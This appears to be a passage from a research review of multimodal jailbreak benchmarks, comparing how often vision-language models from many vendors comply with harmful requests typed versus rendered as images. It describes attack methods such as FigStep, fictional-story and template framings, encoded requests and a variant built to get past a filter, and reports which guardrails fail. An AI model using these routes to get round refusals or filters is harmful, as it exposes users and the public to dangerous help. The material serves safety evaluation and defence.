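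The most likely explanation is that larger models recognize harm better, since they complied less even though they probably read the images at least as well. The results by language give this some support. In all three Qwen releases, the larger models' compliance fell proportionally more in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages, by 3.7, 6.1 and 13.5 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that safety training data is concentrated in those two languages. When a second judge model scored the responses, the gaps were 1.1, 6.6 and 5.5 points, which is smaller in two of the three releases.

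Better reading may still make larger models more vulnerable. Across the 11 smaller models in the benchmark, compliance was higher in English and Chinese than in the other languages when the harm was in the image (34.4% against 31.7%), but lower when it was in the typed request (44.1% against 47.9%). Shi and colleagues' explanation is that models understand images better in the languages they know best, so they recover more of the harmful meaning. If so, larger models may lose some of the protection that smaller models get from misreading other languages.

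### Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-Plus

One pair of models in MMJailBench seems to show the reverse. Qwen3-VL-8B complied with 19.84% of the requests and Qwen3-VL-Plus with 62.02%. Wang and colleagues cite the same technical report for both models, but they ran the 8B model from its public weights and accessed Plus through its vendor's service.

The overall compliance rates for the 8B model and Plus combine typed and rendered requests, so they do not show a gap between the two forms for either model. Wang and colleagues report that the typed and rendered rates differed by 14.4 points in the 8B model and 9.7 points in Plus, but not which was higher. Together with the overall rates, these differences imply that the 8B model complied with about 13% of requests in one form and 27% in the other, and Plus with about 57% and 67%. Plus therefore complied more often with both forms, by at least 30 points,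 but the figures do not show whether rendering increased compliance more in Plus than in the 8B model.

The difference may have little to do with size. The benchmark gives no parameter count for Plus, and its developer may have given it different safety training. The service could also add instructions or filters that the public 8B model lacks, although a filter would normally lower compliance.

The wording of the requests may explain why this pair shows the opposite trend from the Qwen models in Lingua-SafetyBench. Shi and colleagues used straightforward requests, whereas every MMJailBench request has a framing. The two models differed most when the framing was a fictional story, where the 8B model complied in 14% of cases and Plus in 83%. Similarly, when requests were typed, more capable models refused openly harmful requests more often but complied more often with disguised ones. Running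 the open-weight sizes of Qwen3-VL on MMJailBench, with typed and rendered rates reported separately, would test this explanation without relying on Plus.

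## Differences between vendors and between open and proprietary models

Most comparisons between vendors include both models run from public weights, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, and models accessed through a vendor's service, such as Qwen3-VL-Plus. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep the weights of their leading models private, while many other developers publish theirs.

### Sixteen models on the same prompts

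MMJailBench is the widest comparison of vendors so far. Wang and colleagues ran eight of its 16 models from public weights and queried the other eight through the vendors' official interfaces.

| Model (developer) | Access | Compliance rate | Change between typed and rendered (points) | Lower and higher rate of the two forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Service | 2.17% | 3.6 | 0.3% and 3.9% |
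| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Service | 8.96% | 0.8 | 8.5% and 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Alibaba) | Weights | 19.84% | 14.4 | 13% and 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | Service | 30.50% | 34.3 | 13% and 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Service | 35.80% | 34.6 | 19% and 53% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (LMMs-Lab) | Weights | 40.64% | 50.5 | 16% and 67% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | Service | 42.61% | 4.1 | 42% and 46% |
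| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite (ByteDance) | Service | 47.79% | 1.3 | 49% and 50% |
| InternVL3-8B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Weights | 49.12% | 4.6 | 48% and 52% |
| Ministral 3 8B (Mistral AI) | Weights | 51.64% | 19.9 | 42% and 62% |
| Step3-VL-10B (StepFun) | Weights | 53.36% | 10.5 | 48% and 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Alibaba) | Weights | 59.48% | 0.8 | 60% and 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (Alibaba) | Service | 62.02% | 9.7 | 58% and 67% |
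| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | Weights | 66.85% | 13.6 | 61% and 75% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B (Zhipu AI) | Weights | 72.22% | 8.3 | 69% and 77% |
| GLM-4.6V (Zhipu AI) | Service | 78.38% | 1.5 | 77% and 79% |

The compliance rate covers both typed prompts and prompts shown as images, and gives each of nine harm domains equal weight. The change is the published difference between the two forms, without its direction. The last column is calculated from that change and each model's average over all prompts, which differs from the compliance rate by up to two points.

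GPT-5 and Claude had the two lowest compliance rates in all nine domains, with maximums of 4.2% for GPT-5 and 15.2% for Claude. The order of the other models depends more on the topic. Gemini 3 Flash complied with 36.6% of prompts asking for regulated advice (medical, legal or financial) and 11.9% of those about violence, whereas LLaVA-OneVision complied with 21.1% and 49.0%. A benchmark with more prompts about advice could therefore rank LLaVA-OneVision as the safer of the two.

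The framing of the prompt changed some models' compliance even more. When the prompt assigned the model a system role, InternVL3 complied in 0.07% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 0.66%, and GPT-5 and Claude in none. When the prompt used a fictional story, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each complied in about 88% of cases. GPT-5 stayed below 9% in all six framings. Claude complied in at most 10% of cases in five framings and in 32% in the sixth, which asked it to complete a structured template.

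### Open weights against vendor services

Wang and colleagues ran eight models from public weights and reached eight others through services. The open-weight models complied with 51.6% of prompts on average, and the others with 38.5%. Compliance rates differed by up to 52 points among the open-weight models and up to 76 among the others, much more than the 13 points between the two averages. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B complied less often than six of the eight models reached through services, and the model that complied most often was one of those eight.

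GPT-5 and Claude account for most of the difference between the groups. The other six service models average 49.5%, only about two points below the open-weight group. Offering a model as a service does not by itself seem to make it much safer.

The two groups also do not correspond exactly to open and proprietary models. Wang and colleagues label the second group "proprietary-access", which describes how they accessed the models. Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI also appear to have released the weights of GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.5, which the benchmark's description does not mention. Alibaba has published several sizes of Qwen3-VL, but it is unclear whether Plus corresponds to any of them. If GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.5 are moved to the open-weight group, that group averages 52.7% and the six remaining proprietary-access models average 32.3%. The difference grows to about 20 points, mostly because GLM-4.6V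 no longer raises the proprietary-access average.

Three developers have both open and proprietary models, which allows a comparison with the vendor held roughly constant. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied less than half as often as its open-weight Gemma 3 12B. Zhipu's two models differed by only six points, with the proprietary model complying more often. Alibaba's Plus complied more often than either of its open-weight models. The direction of the difference therefore varies by vendor, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of access, because the models also differ in size, release date or both.

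Some of the difference between open-weight and proprietary models could come from comparing small models with large ones. Seven of the eight open-weight models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, while most vendors don't disclose the size of the models they serve. The benchmark has no large model run from its public weights, which would have helped to separate the effect of size from the effect of being open or proprietary.

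### Low rates and small gaps

A model with a low pooled compliance rate can still respond very differently to typed and rendered requests. Gemini 3 Flash has the fourth-lowest pooled rate in the table but the third-largest change between the two forms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a pooled rate of almost 60%, but it complied about equally often with both forms. GPT-5's rate changed by only 3.6 points, but its pooled rate is so low that nearly all of its compliance must come from one form. Claude's pooled rate is four times higher than GPT-5's, and its rate barely changed between forms.

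As shown earlier, the three largest changes, those of LLaVA-OneVision, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, must be drops in compliance when prompts were rendered as images. LLaVA-OneVision therefore complied with about 67% of typed prompts and 16% of rendered ones. It would rank among the most compliant models in the table on typed prompts alone, but among the five least compliant on rendered prompts alone.

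The direction of the other 13 changes is unknown, but the pooled rates limit the total size of the rises. The sizes of the 16 changes add up to 212.5 points. For the pooled rate to fall by 10.1 points per model, falls must exceed rises by about 162 points, so rises among those 13 total about 25 points. Any one of these 13 models might have complied more often with rendered prompts, but few of the larger changes can be rises.

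Both proprietary and open-weight models complied less often, on average, with harmful requests rendered as images than with typed ones. The average drop was between 6 and 11 points for proprietary models and between 9 and 14 points for open-weight models. These ranges overlap, so the published figures do not establish which group had the larger gap.

Misreading could explain some of the largest falls in compliance. The published misreading rate, 4.1% of rendered prompts, pools all the models and amounts to about 5,400 answers. Each model gave 8,160 answers to rendered prompts. LLaVA-OneVision's fall corresponds to about 4,100 fewer compliant answers, so misreading could in principle account for all of it if most of the misread prompts were its own. The three largest falls together correspond to about 9,700 answers, so at least 40% of the combined fall would need another explanation even if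 these three models did all the misreading. For Kimi and Gemini, the explanation could be that they refused rendered prompts more often, that a service filter intervened, or that the framing lost some of its effect when the prompt became a picture.

### Whether the ranking holds in a second benchmark

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, tested five proprietary and five open-weight models on several published jailbreak methods, including FigStep. A judge scored each answer for the severity of harm (1 to 10), how well it fulfilled the request (1 to 5) and how detailed it was (1 to 5). They counted an answer as compliance only if all three scores were at least 3. The comparison has no typed baseline, so the results show how often models comply with FigStep's rendered requests but not the gap in compliance between rendered and typed requests.

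Three of the ten models also appear in MMJailBench, and six more have a close relative there.

| Model family | MMJailBench, both forms | OmniSafeBench-MM, FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.17% | 4.20% |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.96% (4.5) | 4.20% (4) |
| Qwen3-VL, open weights | 19.84% (8B) | 30.93% (30B) |
| Gemini Flash | 30.50% (3) | 15.80% (2.5) |
| Kimi | 35.80% (K2.5) | 39.93% (Kimi-VL) |
| Doubao Seed | 47.79% (2.0 Lite) | 24.33% (1.6 Flash) |
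| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.02% | 13.87% |
| Gemma 3 | 66.85% (12B) | 28.33% (27B) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 72.22% | 51.27% |

GPT-5 and Claude are lowest in both columns and GLM-4.1V is highest, but the order of the families in between differs. The rank correlation between the columns, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, is 0.61 for all nine families and 0.18 without GPT-5 and Claude. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few families.

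The two benchmarks differ most on Qwen3-VL-Plus, which complied with 62% of prompts in MMJailBench and 14% in the other. Mixing typed and rendered prompts cannot explain the gap, because the model complied with at least 57% of each in MMJailBench. More likely, it complies much more readily with MMJailBench's framings and pictures than with FigStep. The judges' thresholds also differ, but compliance rates for GPT-5 and GLM-4.1V, which are also the same models in both benchmarks, differed by far less.

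In the second benchmark, all five proprietary models had lower rates on FigStep than any of the five open-weight models. The proprietary models averaged 12.5%, with a high of 24.3%, and the open-weight models averaged 39.0%, with a low of 28.3%. Jia and colleagues suggest that open-weight models lack strong filters for text in images, but they did not test this by switching any vendor's filter on and off.

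The separation disappears with another method in the same benchmark, which disguises the request so that the model has to decode it before answering. Service models complied in 30.8% of cases on average and open-weight models in 24.5%. The open-weight model DeepSeek-VL2 complied in 0.33% of cases, compared with 44.5% under FigStep. Its answers averaged 1.19 out of 5 for fulfilling the request, close to the minimum, which suggests that it usually failed to decode it. The open-weight group can therefore look safer or less safe depending on how hard the request is to decode.

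It is also unclear whether GPT-5 or Claude complies less often. In MMJailBench, GPT-5 complied about a quarter as often as Claude. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 tied on FigStep. Claude complied less often than GPT-5 under the method that requires decoding (7.5% against 15.3%), but more often under one that distracts the model with several images (14.3% against 9.7%).

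Two studies by Appen, a data-labelling company, used human ratings instead of a judge model. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 professional testers wrote 726 harmful prompts, half typed and half including an image. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave harmful answers to about 11% of the prompts, GPT-4o to 19%, Qwen-VL-Plus to 39% and Pixtral 12B, a model from Mistral AI, to 62%. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested a later model from each vendor on the same prompts and found that the vendors ranked in the same order.

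| Later model | Typed prompts | Prompts with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 19–20% | about 19–20% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen Omni | 33.5% | 35.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |

The differences between the two columns are not compliance gaps as defined earlier, because only 89 of the 363 prompts with an image put the harmful text inside it, while 211 combined harmful typed text with a harmless picture. Even so, as in the two benchmarks, OpenAI and Anthropic models complied less often than most others. But the rates differ widely between studies (GPT-5 complied with 2% of prompts in MMJailBench and about 27% here), probably in part because Ford and colleagues counted any harmful content, while Wang and colleagues required assistance that a person could act on.

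Omni-SafetyBench can't test the ranking of vendors because all four of its proprietary models are versions of Gemini, but it does show how much one vendor's models can differ. Pan and colleagues report that the four complied with 9% to 26% of the requests they understood when a request combined typed text with an image, a video or a sound recording. The open-weight Qwen3-Omni complied with 21%, which is within that range.

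### Service filters

Balakrishnan and colleagues switched off the vendors' guardrails, but the rates Wang and colleagues report include the effect of any filter that was running.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both studies. In MMJailBench, it complied with about 9% of prompts, whether typed or rendered as images. In the other study, with guardrails off, it complied with 46.6% of typed jailbreaks and at most 21.6% of rendered ones. A filter that stops typed jailbreaks more often than rendered ones could explain both the lower rates and the smaller gap in MMJailBench. But the studies also used different prompts and judges, so the comparison is consistent with filters having a large effect without demonstrating it.

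With guardrails off, Claude's rate on typed prompts was only 2.3 points below that of Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open-weight model. On rendered prompts, it was at least 20 points lower at every font size above 6 pixels. The larger gap most likely comes from the model itself, since the guardrails were off, although Claude may also have failed to read some of the images.

Filter settings can also vary between vendors within a single study. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports adjusting Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety settings to reduce refusals, an option Google offers to developers. A rate measured with those settings would not apply to the default service.

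A filter may also fail to catch text in images. Jia and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-4o with each of 13 published defences, which were add-ons separate from OpenAI's own filter. Without any of them, GPT-4o complied with 9.67% of FigStep requests.

| Added defence | What it does | FigStep | Request that must be decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.67% | 56.60% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Checks the input | 9.40% | 55.67% |
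| LlavaGuard | Checks the input | 9.20% | 56.27% |
| ShieldLM | Checks the answer | 9.07% | 56.27% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Checks the answer | 8.53% | 19.93% |
| MLLM-Protector | Checks and rewrites the answer | 4.60% | 0.27% |
| QGuard | Checks the input | 2.60% | 0.13% |
| AdaShield | Adds a defensive instruction | 1.27% | 37.93% |

Eight of the 13 defences lowered the FigStep compliance rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. AdaShield did best on FigStep but left compliance with requests that had to be decoded at almost 38%. Llama Guard 3 did little on FigStep but removed most of the compliance with encoded requests. Checking the model's answer has an advantage with these requests because the check doesn't have to decode them. QGuard and MLLM-Protector lowered both rates a great deal. However, these tests used only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked every picture of text would also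 score well.

These defences differ, so it is risky to assume that hosted models are safer because vendors run filters. Two vendors could both advertise an image filter and get almost opposite results on images of text.

### What the vendor differences come from

Three causes could produce differences between vendors: safety training that includes images, service filters, and a general tendency to refuse. Each should affect compliance differently. A general tendency to refuse lowers compliance with typed and rendered requests alike, and also makes a model refuse more harmless ones. Safety training on images mainly lowers compliance with rendered requests, so it narrows the gap if a model complies more with rendered requests and widens it if the model complies more with typed ones. The effect of a filter depends on whether it reads text in images.

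Image training has the strongest evidence, because researchers can vary the training while keeping the model fixed. Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open-weight model, on four safety datasets, two with only typed examples and two that pair images with text. They compared the model's compliance with typed requests to its compliance with requests whose harmful key phrase appeared as an image of text, counting only requests the model understood.

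| Safety training | Typed requests | Key phrase as an image of text | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 62.3% | +46.7 |
| HH-Harmless (typed examples) | 5.7% | 40.5% | +34.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (typed examples) | 7.8% | 50.4% | +42.7 |
| SPA-VL (image and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | +9.9 |
| VLGuard (image and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | +7.9 |

All four datasets brought the typed rate down to between 5.6% and 7.8%, but the rates with the key phrase in an image ranged from 13.6% to 50.4%. A vendor that tested only typed requests would therefore see almost no difference between the four resulting models. The typed datasets did help somewhat on images, unlike in the earlier test on LLaVA-1.5. If vendors include different amounts of image data in their safety training, that alone could produce differences as large as those between real models. However, the researchers tested only one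 model, which had especially weak refusals on images, and did not measure whether it refused more harmless requests after the training.

The Appen studies suggest that Claude models have a general tendency to refuse. They had the highest share of outright refusals in both generations, and Ford and colleagues attribute their low harm ratings to these refusals rather than to safer answers when they do respond. Claude's nearly identical rates for the two forms in MMJailBench are also consistent with a general tendency to refuse, but could equally result from safety training that covers both forms, or from a filter that reads images as well as typed text.

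Whether frequent refusal should count against a vendor depends on what the comparison is for. Van Doren and Ford argue that refusing to answer is a real safety outcome, because it lowers the risk to people using the model, and that benchmarks scoring only the answers a model gives may reward confident but unsafe ones. They recommend reporting how often a model answers alongside how harmful its answers are. For someone choosing a model to process scanned documents, how often the model refuses harmless text in an image matters just as much. None of the vendor rankings above includes this rate, so readers can't tell whether a model recognises harm in images or tends to refuse images of text whatever they say.

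The role of filters is hardest to measure, because outside researchers usually cannot tell whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. When a vendor serves a model whose weights are public, researchers could run the same typed and rendered prompts through the vendor's interface and on their own copy of the model. Any difference would come from the service's filters or from instructions it adds.

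GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.5 would be good candidates for comparing a downloaded model with the vendor's service, if the published weights match the versions that the vendors serve. GLM-4.6V complied with 78% of prompts through its official interface, so any filter there stopped few of them, and a large difference seems unlikely. Kimi complied far less often with prompts shown as images than with typed ones. If the downloaded model showed the same gap, the cause would be the model itself, which might refuse image prompts more often or read them poorly. If the gap disappeared, Moonshot's service would be the likelier cause.

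## Whether the gap shrank in releases from 2023 to 2026

The first tests comparing typed requests with requests rendered as images date from 2023. Some vision-language models released since then comply with far fewer harmful requests than their predecessors, but few studies have measured whether the gap in compliance between the two forms has also shrunk. In the best-matched pair of releases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, compliance fell sharply from the older model to the newer one, but the gap widened.

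### What would show that the gap shrank

The best evidence would come from one study that gives an older and a newer version of a model the same harmful requests, typed and rendered, with the same judge, number of tries and service settings. That produces four compliance rates, and the change between releases is

change in gap = (rendered − typed, new model) − (rendered − typed, old model)

The gap shrinks if it moves closer to zero, from either side. But a smaller gap does not always mean a safer model. Suppose an older model complies with 10% of typed requests and 50% of rendered ones, a gap of +40 points. Here are four invented successors:

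| What changed in the new model | Typed | Rendered | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses more rendered requests | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| Refuses fewer typed requests | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Complies a fifth as often with both forms | 2% | 10% | +8 |
| Complies 8 points less often with both forms | 2% | 42% | +40 |

The model that refuses fewer typed requests has the same gap as the one that refuses more rendered requests, but it is no safer than the old model on images and much less safe on typed text. The model that complies with both forms a fifth as often as the old model is safer overall, and its gap is 32 points smaller. However, it still complies with rendered requests five times as often as with typed ones, so its refusals transfer to images no better than before. Studies therefore need to report compliance rates for both typed and rendered requests, and the ratio between them is worth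 checking as well as the gap.

The study should report the misreading rate for each release too, since better reading alone could raise compliance with rendered requests.

A change in the gap is also harder to measure than a single compliance rate, because it combines the random errors of four rates. With 500 requests in each form and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the change is about 9 points. With 50 requests, it is about 28 points, so all but the largest changes could go undetected. Giving both models the same requests reduces the margin somewhat.

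Researchers can repeat such a test on open-weight models at any time, because the old weights remain available. Hosted models are harder to retest, because a vendor can change a filter without renaming the model and eventually withdraws old versions.

### OpenAI from GPT-4V to GPT-5

OpenAI published some of the earliest vendor figures in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The company turned a set of typed requests that the model should refuse into screenshots. GPT-4V refused all of them, which met OpenAI's internal target. A separate refusal system ran alongside the model, so the 100% rate describes the service rather than the model alone.

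OpenAI's protections included a service filter that extracted the text from each image and checked it for harmful content, as the company already did with typed text. For the model's extra safety training, OpenAI replaced up to two phrases in each typed harmful request with photographs and trained GPT-4V to refuse the results. The model then refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's own test. That test presumably used the same mixture of words and photographs, so it is weak evidence about images of text.

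Gong and colleagues got a very different result when they tested FigStep on GPT-4V through the ChatGPT website in late 2023. GPT-4V complied with 34% of the requests. Their modified version of FigStep, designed to get past the text-reading filter, raised this to 70%. They conclude that the filter had lowered compliance and that the model's own refusals did not cover images well. The modified version also changed the typed instructions, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

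The 34% rate does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's 100% refusal rate, because Gong and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted a success if any answer gave the requested help. If the tries were independent, the success rate for a single try could be anywhere from about 4% to 34%. It would be about 4% (1 − 0.66^(1/10)) if every question had the same chance of success, and 34% if GPT-4V always answered some questions and never answered the rest.

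The questions probably differed as well. The test appears to have used the set of 50 questions described earlier, 15 of which concern legal, financial or health advice. If GPT-4V answered those 15 as readily as the open-weight models did, they could account for most of the 17 successes. OpenAI's screenshots came from requests the company had already decided the model should refuse.

Several later studies also used FigStep on OpenAI's models.

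| Model | Study | Compliance with FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Gong and colleagues, any of ten tries | 34% |
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues, one try | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Jia and colleagues | 9.67% |
| GPT-5 | Jia and colleagues | 4.20% |

The rates fall with each release if GPT-4V is compared with the two models that Jia and colleagues tested. But the two results for GPT-4o differ by almost 10 points, more than the 5.5-point drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The drop from GPT-4V is also hard to interpret because results for that model differ, and Zhang and colleagues found that it refused every image of a short harmful phrase they tested.

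The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is more reliable, because both results come from the same benchmark and judge. The benchmark's published FigStep rates are all consistent with a sample of 1,500 requests per model, and at that size a drop of 5.5 points would be larger than chance. Compliance with the benchmark's disguised requests, which a model has to decode, also fell from 56.6% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for GPT-5. Requests shown as images of text therefore became less effective against OpenAI's models between these two releases, at least with FigStep's wording.

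The benchmark doesn't include typed requests for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap shrank. Chen and colleagues did include them, but GPT-4o complied with almost no plain requests, whether shown as text or as images, so there was little gap left to close by then.

The gap between typed and image prompts can be larger for jailbreaks. GPT-4o's compliance was 27.9 points lower when Balakrishnan and colleagues rendered typed jailbreaks as images, while GPT-5's rates for the two forms in MMJailBench differed by only 3.6 points. But GPT-5 complied with so few prompts that even this small gap meant nearly all of its compliance came from one form. The two gaps are also hard to compare because the studies used different prompts and Balakrishnan and colleagues had switched the guardrails off.

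### OpenAI's image tests since GPT-5.1

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four successive releases on the same test of harmful requests that combine typed text with an image. The table shows the share of outputs that broke OpenAI's content rules, calculated from the published share that did not.

| Kind of content | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
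| Extremism | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Self-harm | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Erotic | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

There is no clear trend. The average across the four kinds of content stayed between 0.7% and 1.5%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than earlier models, but the differences were not statistically significant. With rates this low, a later model could not improve much on an earlier one.

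OpenAI reran the older models instead of copying their scores from earlier cards, so the results for all four come from the same test in comparable conditions. But it used the latest version of each, so the results may differ slightly from those at launch.

These figures cannot measure a compliance gap, because the test has no typed version of the same requests. OpenAI also does not describe the harmful part as text inside the image. The card reports a separate test of challenging conversations, in which 7.5% of GPT-5.5's outputs on extremism broke the rules, compared with 1.3% in the image test. The difference does not show that the model is safer with images, because OpenAI built the conversation test from cases in which its existing models gave poor answers, so a higher failure rate is expected.

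The image test also no longer covers the requests that most resemble FigStep's. OpenAI removed its image tests for illicit behaviour and attack planning because it measures those harms in its tests of disallowed content. Before GPT-5.4, it had also replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one that uses multi-turn conversations. Such changes can make sense when models score close to the maximum, but they make it difficult to follow one measure from 2023 to 2026.

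High scores on standard tests don't show how well a model resists attempts to get past its refusals. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that every model it tested did much worse under adversarial prompts than on standard benchmarks, with both typed text and images. GPT-5.2 had the most consistent results.

OpenAI reports that its newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, answers challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. These requests came from real use and from human testers trying to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. If that holds for images, it would rule out the simplest explanation for a drop in compliance with harmful requests, which is that the model refuses more of everything. But the safety comparison covers challenging requests in general and does not compare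 images with typed text.

### Two generations from four vendors

The two Appen studies come closer to a fair comparison of releases, because human raters judged an earlier and a later model from each of four vendors on the same 726 prompts. The vendors ranked in the same order both times, but their rates moved in different directions. The later models' rates below are averages of their results on typed prompts and prompts with an image.

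| Vendor | Earlier model | Harmful answers | Later model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 11% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 19–20% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | about 19% | GPT-5 | about 27% |
| Alibaba | Qwen-VL-Plus | about 39% | Qwen Omni | about 34% |
| Mistral AI | Pixtral 12B | about 62% | Pixtral Large | about 55% |

Rates rose for the two vendors that had the lowest and fell for the two that had the highest. If the only change between the studies had been stricter raters, all four rates should have risen. Stricter raters therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, although they could have exaggerated the rises and hidden part of the falls.

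GPT-5's rise conflicts with the results from Jia and colleagues, in which it complied less often than GPT-4o. Professional testers created the Appen prompts and could vary their approach from one to the next, whereas FigStep applies one fixed method that vendors have known about since 2023. A vendor could train a model to recognise FigStep without making it much safer against other prompts. The scoring may also explain the conflict, since the Appen raters counted any harmful content and Jia and colleagues used a stricter standard.

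Most of the images in these prompts contain no harmful text, so the rates are evidence about overall safety, and how each vendor's gap changed remains unknown.

Since at least 2024, Claude models have complied with few harmful requests shown as plain images of text. Claude 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each complied with less than 5% in tests using short phrases or FigStep, so later releases had little room to improve.

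Compliance rates for Google's models fell with each release tested. Gemini Pro complied with 51% of the short phrases in the test by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 15.8% of FigStep requests in the test by Jia and colleagues, and Gemini 3 Flash with about 13% of rendered prompts in MMJailBench. However, the three tests used different requests, and Pro and Flash are separate lines of models. If Google did make its models more cautious with images of text, the gap may have grown in the opposite direction, since Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rate was about 34 points lower for rendered prompts than for typed ones.

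### Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL

MMJailBench includes one pair of successive open-weight models of nearly the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Wang and colleagues tested both with the same 16,320 prompts and the same judge, and ran them from their public weights, so a vendor's filter could not have affected the results.

Compliance fell from 59.48% in the older model to 19.84% in the newer one, but the difference between typed prompts and prompts shown as images grew from 0.8 to 14.4 points. The newer model complied about twice as often with one form as with the other.

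The published figures do not show which form Qwen3-VL complied with more often, but the possible outcomes are limited:

| If Qwen3-VL complied more often with | Fall in compliance, typed | Fall in compliance, rendered |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered prompts | about 48 points | about 34 points |
| Typed prompts | about 34 points | about 48 points |

Compliance fell by at least 33 points for both typed and rendered prompts, so the newer model is much safer on this benchmark. The gap between the two forms grew, whichever one the newer model complied with more. If it complied more with rendered prompts, its new refusals transferred only partly to images. If it complied more with typed prompts, it became especially cautious with images of text, or perhaps misread more of them.

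The tests of Qwen3-VL by Chen and colleagues and by Balakrishnan and colleagues do not settle the direction, because neither used MMJailBench's framings.

Lingua-SafetyBench also allows a comparison of the two releases, because its smaller models have similar average sizes in each. Their average compliance fell 21.9 points between releases, from 55.2% to 33.3%, when the harm was in the typed request. It fell 10.9 points, from 42.4% to 31.5%, when key phrases appeared in an image of text.

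Compliance fell by about 40% relative to its earlier level for typed harmful requests and by about 26% for images of text. The typed and image halves of the benchmark use different requests, so their compliance rates are hard to compare directly. The declines are easier to compare because each half kept the same requests from one release to the next. The larger decline for typed requests is consistent with refusals improving mainly on typed text. But the newer models may also have been able to read the text in more of the images, which would have hidden part of any improvement in their refusals.

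The change in MMJailBench also varied by framing. Compliance fell in five of the six framings, by as much as 74 points when the prompt used a fictional story. In the sixth, which assigned the model a system role, it rose from 0.7% to 22.3%. Testing only that framing would have made the newer model look less safe.

The drop also varied by topic. Compliance with requests for sexual content fell from 50.8% to 4.7%, and with requests about violence from 66.9% to 11.2%. Compliance with requests about cyber abuse fell only from 67.3% to 37.6%. The gap may also vary by topic, so a single average for each release could hide a topic where the gap shrank.

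### Other open-weight families

The two GLM models in MMJailBench show the opposite pattern to Qwen's. GLM-4.6V complied with more prompts than the earlier GLM-4.1V-9B (78.38% versus 72.22%), but the gap between the two forms narrowed from 8.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B → GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|
| Overall compliance | 59.5% → 19.8% | 72.2% → 78.4% |
| Difference between forms (points) | 0.8 → 14.4 | 8.3 → 1.5 |
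| Higher rate divided by lower rate | 1.01 → 2.1 | 1.12 → 1.02 |

GLM-4.6V complies with most harmful requests, whether typed or rendered as images, so its small gap is not a sign of progress. The comparison is also less controlled than Qwen's, because GLM-4.6V is a larger model and Wang and colleagues accessed it through its vendor's service.

MMJailBench includes only one Gemma model and one InternVL model, so it can't be used to compare releases within either family. Comparing InternVL3's result on one benchmark with InternVL 2.5's result on another would mix the effect of the release with differences in prompts and judges.

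There is even less evidence for Llama. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 4 models were vulnerable to altered images and Gemini 2.5 models to altered sound. They tested no earlier versions of either, so their results do not show whether the new releases were more vulnerable than the old ones.

A series drawn from several studies can be misleading, as it is for LLaVA. Across successive releases, the gap seems to shrink by half and then reverse, but each figure comes from a different test: +26.6 points for LLaVA-1.5 7B (Gong and colleagues), +13.9 for LLaVA-1.6 34B (Lee and colleagues) and about −51 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (Wang and colleagues).

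Most of that apparent trend could come from the tests, which differ in their wording and typed baselines. The models also differ in size and in the language models they use. Their weights are public, so running all three on any one of these tests would show how much of the trend remains.

### How recent the tested models are

Independent tests usually appear well after the models they cover. MMJailBench came out in August 2026, but the OpenAI model it tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5. A September 2026 study by Lee and colleagues found higher compliance with requests shown as images of text, but it tested models from 2024 and 2025, so it can't show whether the latest releases have the same weakness.

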